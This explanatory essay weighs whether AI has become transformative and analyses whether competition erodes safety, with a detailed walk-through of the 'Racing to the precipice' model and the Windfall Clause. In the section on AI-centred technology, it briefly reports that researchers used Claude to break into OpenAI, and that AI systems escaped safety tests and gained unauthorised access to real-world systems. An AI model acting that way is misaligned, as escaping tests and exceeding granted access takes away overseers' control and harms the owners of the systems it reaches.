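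Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof in full without a laboratory. New technologies usually need physical experiments. In the volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues, the economist Ben Jones argues that experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit the pace of innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Of these limits, only experiments count against AI on this test, because approval and adoption are not really scientists' work.

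AI research involves little laboratory work, so it is a natural place to look for AI doing research unaided. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, report that Anthropic said in September that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The two figures measure different things, and AI that leads a project may still need human help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", so that AI improves AI, which implies that the loop is not yet closed.

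This test is probably the closest of the three to being met. AI can already do some research alone at the highest level, but nobody has shown that it can take a major technology from idea to working product without people. The test also requires the technology to cause a transition.

### The jobs test

To pass the jobs test, AI would have to do the work of most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or of jobs that paid over half the world's wages, unaided and at roughly human cost. The job-count version would be very hard to pass without capable robots, since more than a quarter of the world's workers were in farming in 2016 and many others in factories, construction and transport. The wage version is easier. Rich countries pay a large share of the world's wages, and in the United States 62% of workers are in office, professional, managerial and sales occupations. AI that could do nearly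 all such work might pass without robots.

Today's AI can't yet do so unaided. Coding is one of the fields where AI is strongest, so if people still have to help with most code changes at a leading AI company, they presumably have to help with much other office work too. But frontier AI code may need more supervision than routine correspondence does.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects about 14% of American work, and 22% in office and professional occupations, based on late-2025 data on how people use Claude. This understates what AI can do, because it leaves out tasks that AI could do but people rarely give it. The estimate also predates the mathematics results described above. For 2030, they assume AI will affect between 20% and 50% of work. Only the top of that range comes near Karnofsky's threshold, and the range is for the United States, not the world.

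Employment figures are a poor guide to this test because employers can be slow to use AI's capabilities, but they do show that no general replacement of workers has begun. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a gap equal to roughly 1% of all American jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study names AI as a possible cause, but AI could do far less office work unaided in 2023 than it can now, so it is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

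### The test for AI-centred technology

AI could also qualify as transformative if a technology built around it, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of a transition. Computer hacking is one candidate. Hashim and colleagues report that security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. The leaders who signed the September statement also warned that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

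These incidents are serious, and they are evidence of danger whether or not AI is transformative. But neither hacking nor any other use of AI has reorganised economies or governments on anything like the scale of industrialisation. This test is the furthest of the three from being met, although that could change suddenly, for example if one state gained a lasting ability to disable its rivals' weapons.

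### Why economic change can lag behind

Much of the delay is because people still use AI for only a small share of work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about 10% of the work it could affect. Since it could affect 14% of all work, they used it for about 1.4% of all work. If AI makes people 35% more productive at that work, the paper's lowest assumption, the overall gain is about half a percent. Spread over several years, that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in growth.

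Some growth figures have been higher. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson claimed that American productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025, a rate at which it would double in 26 years. That is encouraging for optimists, but productivity grew about as fast during the internet boom around 2000, so this growth is far from a new industrial revolution.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit the gains from those it can. A new drug that takes two years of analysis and eight years of laboratory work and trials would still take eight years if AI cut the analysis to nothing. For this reason, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues call this a probable lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

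Companies also have to reorganise. In another chapter of the volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model AI as a sudden supply of "genius". In their model, most of it goes to waste at first, because companies have designed their work so that it rarely requires solving unusual problems, and managers take time to redesign it.

Korinek and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been "relatively muted". They think this could mean that the effects will stay small, or that an extreme scenario has only just begun. Their three scenarios start from the same conditions in 2026 and barely diverge before the end of 2027, so current economic data can't show which is right.

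### The 2016 forecast

In May 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He expected further investigation to confirm that figure, and was highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He relied heavily on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic. Karnofsky admitted that the three were friends and not a representative sample, and that he could not expect to convince outsiders.

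He thought that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, might need only one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance, and perhaps none. He also understood that researchers were struggling to combine deep learning with symbolic and logical reasoning. Ten years later, an AI system built on deep learning helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. With more than nine years left, 10% now looks low, even as a minimum. The outcome will be strong evidence about the forecast only if transformative AI arrives by then. Arrival would favour a 10% forecast over a 1% forecast by ten to one, whereas non-arrival would favour the 1% forecast by only 1.1 to one, because the two forecasts gave that outcome a 90% and a 99% chance.

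## The argument that competition erodes safety, premise by premise

Companies can race towards transformative AI without agreeing on what it will look like or when it will arrive. The argument that such a race erodes safety has four premises:

1. Arriving first brings a large gain that later arrivals do not share.
2. Safety work costs speed.
3. Much of the harm from a failure falls on others, or on everyone whoever wins.
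4. Rivals cannot bind themselves, or observe each other well enough, to hold back.

The conclusion is that each competitor invests less in safety than all of them would choose together.

The argument depends on all four premises. If arriving first were worth little, nobody would have to hurry, and if safety took no time, a company in a hurry would have no reason to skip it. A company that paid for all the harm it caused would weigh the danger properly even in a race, and rivals that could make binding agreements would agree to be careful. But each premise is a matter of degree, so evidence against one may shrink the problem without removing it.

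### What the first to arrive gains

Askell and colleagues list some ordinary advantages of leading a market. The leader can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to leave, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do.

A much larger advantage might come from AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once AI can do most of this work, a developer's progress will depend on how good its best systems are at research, so even a small lead will become insurmountable. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and automated research makes progress ten times faster. When the follower reaches the point where the speed-up begins, it is still three months behind, but the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. Whether this lead decides the race depends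 on what the leader can do with its better systems in three months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would be decisive. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival with only today's systems, but not one slightly behind. They also report the argument that diminishing returns to computing power and data make it easier to catch up with the frontier than to push it forward. If well-resourced thieves can steal a model, the leader may not keep a large advantage for long.

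So far, followers have caught up within months. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap between open-weight models and the best proprietary ones, and lists several estimates on its page *Open-weight models*. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| What the tests measure | How far open-weight models lag | Source |
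|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Computer hacking and defence, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Various abilities, public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various abilities, private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, which may be why the gap is wider on private ones. The gap also depends on which ability is measured. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But the benchmarks did not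 specifically test hacking, and the October estimate of six to seven months is within Amodei's range.

Trailing developers catch up partly because the leaders' methods leak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Researchers change jobs and gossip, and developers train their models on the outputs of better ones, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing with Claude.

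*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a formula for how long a leader would stay ahead if it stopped. Let $G$ be the gap and $a$ the amount the follower closes each month by its own research, and let a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap leak across each month. The follower then draws level after

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. A lead equal to a year of the follower's own research would last twelve months without leaks, but just under eight if a tenth of the remaining gap leaked each month.

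Leaks probably do not fully explain why leads in capability do not last. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, although training on a rival's outputs might reduce that disadvantage severalfold. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and this did not produce a lasting gap in capability. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnects judged that copying from American models had contributed fairly little and that the company had applied known methods well. If so, better secrecy would help the leaders less than they might hope.

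The evidence on customers is mixed. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied business use of AI models, mainly on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of them. The leading model usually held first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. But most firms that used several models relied on one for more than 90% of their use. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability and still attracted less than 30% of use, so a follower that matches the leader's scores doesn't necessarily win its customers. New Anthropic models mostly replaced older Anthropic models. MIT FutureTech's summary of this research, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, concludes that demand for a new model rarely comes from a rival developer's customers.

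Individual users seem less loyal. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of respondents used at least two AI assistants and 53% used at least three, though the respondents were unusually interested in technology. ChatGPT was still the most widely used, which may reflect its early start.

These figures make a permanent commercial lead look unlikely, but companies may still have good reason to hurry. If the best model keeps its place for only a few months, a company that spends three extra months on testing may release a model that is never the best. Quick imitation can make delay more costly. Imitation reduces the pressure to hurry only if coming second is nearly as profitable as coming first, which does happen. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers can use the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for regulators to decide, and that some economists think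 these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

The present market is also weak evidence of what would happen once AI had automated its own development. Epoch AI expects that the companies with the most computing power may then pull further ahead, because they can run more of the best systems on research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that competition depends on what the people in charge believe. If they think the first company to build AGI will decide humanity's future, they will race for it even if they are wrong.

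### What safety costs in speed

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for its safety is "faster and easier" than building it safely. Askell and colleagues need only the weaker claim that an extra dollar spent on safety adds less speed than an extra dollar spent elsewhere. Even if safety work makes a company somewhat faster, the company might spend the money on other work that speeds it up more.

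Much safety work also improves the product. Language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence, and Trout points out that this unreliability keeps them out of critical work in finance, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Developers have kept refining methods that train models on human feedback, which also make the models more useful. Protecting a model from theft reduces the risk of misuse and preserves the company's lead. Competition should lead companies to spend more on preventing failures that are frequent and annoy paying customers.

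Other safety work mostly causes delay. If a company spends a month testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the model passes, customers receive the same model a month later. Research into controlling much more capable systems may bring no benefit before the next release, or the one after that. Trout thinks companies neglect such work because preventing rare disasters brings no reliable commercial reward, and because start-ups have to show rapid revenue growth.

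As evidence, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question gave biased AI as an example of a safety research topic, which might mean that respondents considered catastrophic risks the most neglected. But they may instead have thought bias less important, and the survey did not measure what companies spend.

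A large cut in the effort spent on capability research can cause only a small delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share of computing power for capability research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens this period only from 18 months to 22, because the total supply of computing power keeps growing. A company without rivals might accept a four-month delay, but a company with a four-month lead could lose first place.

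### Who pays for the harm

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures. The premise that AI companies can leave others to bear much of the harm therefore depends on how effectively these groups penalize AI companies.

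Courts struggle when harm is widespread, delayed or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-made intimate images, whose victims are not the developer's customers. Trout judged that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion liability for a large accident, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that many AI start-ups could not. He was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both grown much larger since. But a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion, and courts might not survive the worst ones.

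A company that could not pay all its victims might still be careful for fear of bankruptcy, which would deprive its owners of future profits. In a model that Trout describes, a company can take more care than society needs if an accident is the main threat to its survival, but it takes too little if the main threat is poor profits. Trout thinks the second case fits AI start-ups that are spending their cash quickly and fear falling behind.

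Existing insurance policies cover many everyday AI failures, according to Trout, but almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and insurers have begun to exclude more AI risks. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants governments to require insurance against catastrophes. An insurer pays for a disaster whichever company wins the market, so it has no reason to trade safety for speed. It could set minimum standards and fund research, as American car insurers did when they set up an institute to test vehicles. But charging each developer a fair price for its risk would not by itself change the value of building transformative AI first. Insurers might also struggle to price a disaster that has never happened.

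Reputation gives the whole industry a reason to be careful. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash it would bring. But a company can get much of the benefit of its rivals' caution without being as careful itself. Trout also reports research suggesting that reputation protects consumers less as competition increases. The number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD, although a few large companies still dominate.

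Competition can produce too much safety research as well as too little. When products are close substitutes, a company that makes its product slightly safer can take many customers from its rivals. Those sales benefit the company but mostly not society, so companies may overspend on winning them. In economic models that Trout reviews, companies take too much care when products are close enough substitutes, and too little otherwise. Most business customers strongly prefer a single AI model, which suggests that AI models may not be close enough substitutes for companies to take too much care, but there are no conclusive figures.

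Research costs, however, can lead competing companies to do less safety research. Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and the market has 100 million customers. A single company serving the whole market would pay $1 per customer, but if five equal companies each carried out the project separately, each would pay $5 per customer. If one company publishes its results, the other four get them for free, so each has some reason to wait. Trout thinks this is especially likely to hold back exploratory safety research. Companies might also take too much care, but mainly to prevent accidents that hurt customers, since people rarely choose an AI model because it is less dangerous to strangers.

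Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would not end the race by itself. Gan attributes between 44% and 65% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize, depending on how dangerous the technology is, and the rest to companies' disregard for each other's losses.

### When rivals can trust each other

Rivals may be unable to agree to slow down even if they would all prefer to. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely.

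| Condition | What it means | What affects it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to hold back | Outsiders see a company's releases but little of its private work |
| Shared upside | Holding back together is worth more | Customers may pay more for safer products |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | A cautious company may soon lose its lead |
| Low advantage | Racing past a cautious rival brings less | Close competition raises the gain, while fines lower it |
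| Shared downside | Racing together is worse for everyone | One accident could damage the whole industry |

The conditions can partly substitute for one another. Let $a$ be a company's payoff from mutual restraint, $b$ from restraint alone, $c$ from racing past a cautious rival, and $d$ from mutual racing. If $a$ is greater than $c$ and $d$ is greater than $b$, restraint is the better choice when the company's confidence in its rival exceeds

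$$\frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

In the stag hunt described earlier, the payoffs were 4, 0, 3 and 2, so each company had to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would show restraint. Raising $a$ or $b$ by 1, or lowering $c$ or $d$ by 1, reduces this to one-half. A policy can therefore help without making the companies trust each other more. For example, a government might promise contracts to companies that keep to a safety standard, so that a company that showed restraint would lose less if its rivals cheated.

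Competitors in some other industries have set up schemes to regulate themselves. American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry has a similar programme, Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. Its example therefore supports backing cooperation with law more than it supports leaving cooperation to the companies.

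AI companies have begun to make shared commitments. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Gan notes that it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It could still build trust, since audits give companies better evidence of what their rivals are doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on whether voluntary measures work in the long run.

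Companies may find it easier to cooperate on research than on speed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as one way to avoid a race to the bottom. Rivals can read what a company publishes but may not notice if it secretly trains a larger model. The participant in the expert survey who warned about an AI Three Mile Island suggested that developers form a jointly owned insurance company through which they could police one another.

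Differences in how companies judge the risks could still undermine such schemes. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated sees little harm in racing, and more cautious rivals that know this have less reason to trust it. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about what rivals want. That will help only where the beliefs are mistaken, and some developers may understand the risks and still prefer to race.

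### Eroded compared with what?

Competition may reduce safety below the level a monopolist would choose, the level the companies would choose together, or the level that would be best for society. Askell and colleagues mostly compare competing companies with companies that face no competition. They call this a collective action problem only when safety also falls below the level the companies themselves would prefer.

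Suppose two similar companies can each adopt three safety measures:

- Making answers more reliable costs $20 million. A company that does this alone gains $30 million, of which $22 million comes from its rival. If both do it, each gains only $8 million, from new customers. Each company's improvement is worth $40 million to society.
- A basic test for dangerous abilities costs $10 million. It reduces each company's expected loss from a disaster by $6 million, and the public's by $50 million.
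- An extended test costs another $10 million. It reduces each company's expected loss by a further $2 million, and the public's by another $50 million.

The table gives the spending on each of the two businesses. The third column covers the case where the companies agree on a common rule for testing but still compete for customers.

| Measure | Competing companies | Monopolist owning both | Common rule on testing | Best for society |
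|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers | $20m | – | $20m | $20m |
| Basic test | – | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Extended test | – | – | – | $10m |
| Total | $20m | $10m | $30m | $40m |

The competing companies both improve reliability, because each would otherwise lose customers to the other. Neither runs the basic test, which would cost it $10 million and save it only $6 million. A monopolist has no rival to take customers from, so it does not improve reliability. But it does run the basic test, because it owns both businesses and the test saves it $12 million.

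Competition has therefore doubled safety spending compared with the monopolist, but cut it by a third compared with the common rule. It has also eliminated spending on preventing a disaster, so total safety spending would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. If the companies could coordinate on everything, they would agree to drop the reliability work too, since each pays $20 million for it and gains only $8 million. The public would be better off if they coordinated only on testing.

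The speed that is best for the companies jointly can also differ from the speed that is best for society. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interests would stretch it to 69 months. That calculation leaves out the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner, which would favor a shorter period, and the losses a catastrophe would impose on everyone outside the companies, which would favor a longer one.

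## The first formal model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple model to quantify how much a race reduces safety, depending on the number of competitors, how much each minds losing, and what they know about one another. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit it as the first formal account of a race to the bottom in AI. Many later models change one or two of its assumptions.

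### Teams, scores and payoffs

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

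A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI works, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

A team's enmity depends on both how much it dislikes losing and how much it fears disaster. Suppose a team values a safe win at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −3. Adding 3 to each value and dividing by 4 converts them to the model's scale, where they become 1, 0.75 and 0, so the team's enmity is 0.25. If it thought a disaster was no worse than losing, its enmity would be 1. Convincing competitors that a disaster would be terrible therefore lowers enmity, even if their feelings about each other don't change.

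The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If $\mu$ is 0.5, that is enough for the weakest possible team to beat the strongest possible team that takes full precautions. If $\mu$ is 10, one point will rarely change who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium in three cases: when no team knows any team's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when capabilities are public. They suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, as each reduces its safety slightly in response to the others.

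### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case in which a team does not know its own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since all the teams have the same information, they choose the same safety level $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. To find $s$, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$.

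1. Its score rises by $\varepsilon$, which raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. The number of teams makes no difference to this figure. There are $n - 1$ rivals that the team might overtake, but overtaking one wins the race only if all the others are further back, which has an average probability of $1/(n-1)$.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth $s - s(1 - e) = se$, because the AI works with probability $s$ whoever builds it. The expected gain is therefore $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
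3. With probability $1/n$ the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work. The expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so no team has a reason to change its safety level:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is $1 - s$. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and $\mu = 2$, safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%.

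More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's recklessness harms it only if it wins. A team with one rival has a 50% chance of winning and facing the risk created by its own shortcuts, while a team with nine rivals has only a 10% chance.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team can now match its safety to its capability $x$, and weak teams have more reason to take risks. A team beats all its rivals with probability $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$. The proportional increase in this probability per unit of $x$ is $(n-1)/x$, which is larger when $x$ is small. Cutting corners therefore raises a weak team's chance of winning by a larger proportion than a strong team's.

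More capable teams also take more precautions, which brings the scores closer together. If a rival is 0.1 more capable and spends half of that advantage on safety, its score is only 0.05 higher, so it is easier to overtake. Let $s'$ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. Balancing the gain from a small cut against the loss, as before, gives

$$e(n-1)\,s = x(1 - s'), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(x) = \frac{x}{e(n-1)+1},$$

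again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and only a team with a capability of 2 or more chooses complete safety.

Learning its own capability never makes a team safer. The denominator, $en + (1 - e)$, is at least $en$, so even a team with the highest possible capability, $\mu$, chooses a safety level of at most $\mu/(en)$. That is the level it would have chosen without knowing its capability, and weaker teams choose no higher.

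The most capable team always wins, so the probability of disaster depends on how capable the best team is likely to be. Writing $K$ for $e(n-1)+1$, it is

$$\begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{n\mu}{(n+1)K} & \text{if } \mu < K, \\[2ex] \dfrac{K^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} & \text{if } \mu \ge K. \end{cases}$$

### When capabilities are public

Only the gap between the two best teams, $\Delta$, now matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety $s$. To overtake it, the second team must take fewer precautions than the leader by slightly more than $\Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. The two are equal when

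$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

If the leader were any safer, the second team would overtake it, and being less safe would add risk for no benefit. Once the gap is at least $e$, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also work out the second team's safety level, which is $1 - e$ times the leader's. With an enmity $e$ of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.6 and the second team 0.3. Their scores are then level, so the leader cannot add precautions without falling behind.

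A close race is very dangerous. If enmity is 1 and the gap is 0.1, the probability of disaster is 90%. Averaged over all possible gaps, it is

$$\begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \text{if } \mu < e, \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \dfrac{(\mu - e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} & \text{if } \mu \ge e. \end{cases}$$

### The probability of disaster

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and $\mu = 2$, the no-information formula gives complete safety. With private information, $K$ is 2, so the probability of disaster is $2^2/(3 \times 2^2)$, or one-third. With public information, the probability is $1 - 2/3 + 1/12$, or about 0.42. The table lists these results and four other examples.

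| Teams ($n$) | Enmity ($e$) | Weight on skill ($\mu$) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

**More teams usually raise the risk.** Going from two teams to five, with an enmity of 1 and $\mu = 2$, raises it in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can lower the risk when information is private and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 6$, the risk of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

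**More enmity raises the risk.** With five teams and $\mu = 2$, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67% to about 45% in the other two cases. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

**The risk falls as skill matters more.** With two teams and an enmity of 1, doubling $\mu$ from 2 to 4 cuts the private-information risk from 33% to 8%. The technology largely determines $\mu$, but funders could favour lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. A higher $\mu$ also widens the gap in skill between the teams, and the model cannot separate this effect from that of skill mattering more. A race between two equally skilled leading companies would still be dangerous, even if skill mattered a great deal.

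**More information can raise the risk**, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. In their model, the teams are always safest when they know nothing, but whether private or public information is the next safest depends on the circumstances. When $\mu$ is large, private information is safer, because a disaster is then likely only if every team happens to be weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to $1/\mu^n$. With public information, a disaster is likely if just the top two teams are close, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to $1/\mu$.

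When $\mu$ and enmity are both low, public information is safer. For two teams with $\mu = 1$ and an enmity of 0.01, so that neither much minds losing, the formulas give a 34% risk of disaster with private information and about 1% with public information. With private information, the weakest possible team is almost sure to lose, so it risks little by cutting its precautions to pass slightly more capable teams. Those teams cut theirs to stay ahead, and so on up the scale of capability. With public information, a small gap in capability is enough to make the weaker team give up.

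Rivals who are nearly indifferent to losing seem unlikely to run a one-in-three risk of disaster. The result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that a larger lead gives a higher chance of winning, and find that public information is then often safer than private information, even when enmity is high.

The finding about information is also a poor argument for secrecy because the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

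### How far the assumptions matter

Armstrong and colleagues (2016) added in the abstract of the journal version that the results would be a guide to policy if they held in more realistic models. Several of the model's assumptions substantially affect its results.

Each team chooses its safety level only once, so Fudenberg and Koh call the model a static game. Later dynamic models, including their own, let companies change speed as they watch each other. In a longer race, a leader could add precautions if it found its rivals far behind, or drop some if it found them close. Teams that choose only once also can't threaten to retaliate later, so the model may be too pessimistic about restraint.

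In the original model, teams choose how much safety to adopt. Roussel and colleagues instead model two states that choose either to pause or to race, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find two outcomes that the original model lacks. One is a stag hunt, and in the other the leader pauses while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

The model subtracts safety from a team's score, so the last precaution lowers the score as much as the first. In practice, a company can probably fix its most obvious faults without slowing down much. Emery-Xu and colleagues call their own version of this assumption restrictive. They cite work in which states choose more safety when the trade-off is more concave, which roughly means that the first precautions reduce speed only a little.

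Complete safety also takes away one point however capable the AI is, although more capable systems may be harder to make safe. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let the difficulty of safety change with performance, at a rate $\theta$. Suppose a company doubles its computing power for both safety and performance, and each improves with the square root of its computing power. If $\theta$ is 0, performance doesn't affect how hard safety is, and the company's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%. If $\theta$ is 2, they fall by 29%, because the added difficulty outweighs the extra safety work. The paper also allows $\theta$ to be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars if customers refuse to buy unsafe ones.

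*Racing to the precipice* is probably too optimistic in assuming that teams already know how to make AI safe. In its model, a team can choose complete safety, so disasters happen only because teams are unwilling to take every precaution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so even a team that takes every known precaution may face a serious risk. The lost research time could matter a lot. In Gan's takeoff model, a year of safety research at the usual effort reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%.

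The teams in the model differ only in capability. If they also differed in enmity, a reckless competitor could make a careful one less safe. When capabilities are public, the leader has to choose a safety level low enough that the second team will not overtake it, so the $e$ in $\Delta/e$ is the second team's enmity, not the leader's. With a gap of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 if its rival's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if its rival's enmity is 1. A company that fears disaster may therefore behave almost as recklessly as a rival that dismisses it.

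Finally, only the winner can cause a disaster in the model. But AI developers run risky tests long before anyone wins, and a company that eventually loses could have a serious accident before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's precautions count too. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 1, the teams' safety level in the no-information case falls by half. Each side's precautions still slow it down as much as before, but they do only half as much to protect its prize if it wins.

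### Sharing the winnings

Enmity is the quantity in the model that competitors could most easily change by agreement. If the winner had to share its prize, losing would be less bad, and competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*, Nick Bostrom first proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, mainly as a way to deal with unemployment and inequality. They wanted companies to commit before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits.

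They suggested a scale that works like income tax, with higher rates on profits that make up a larger share of the world economy.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

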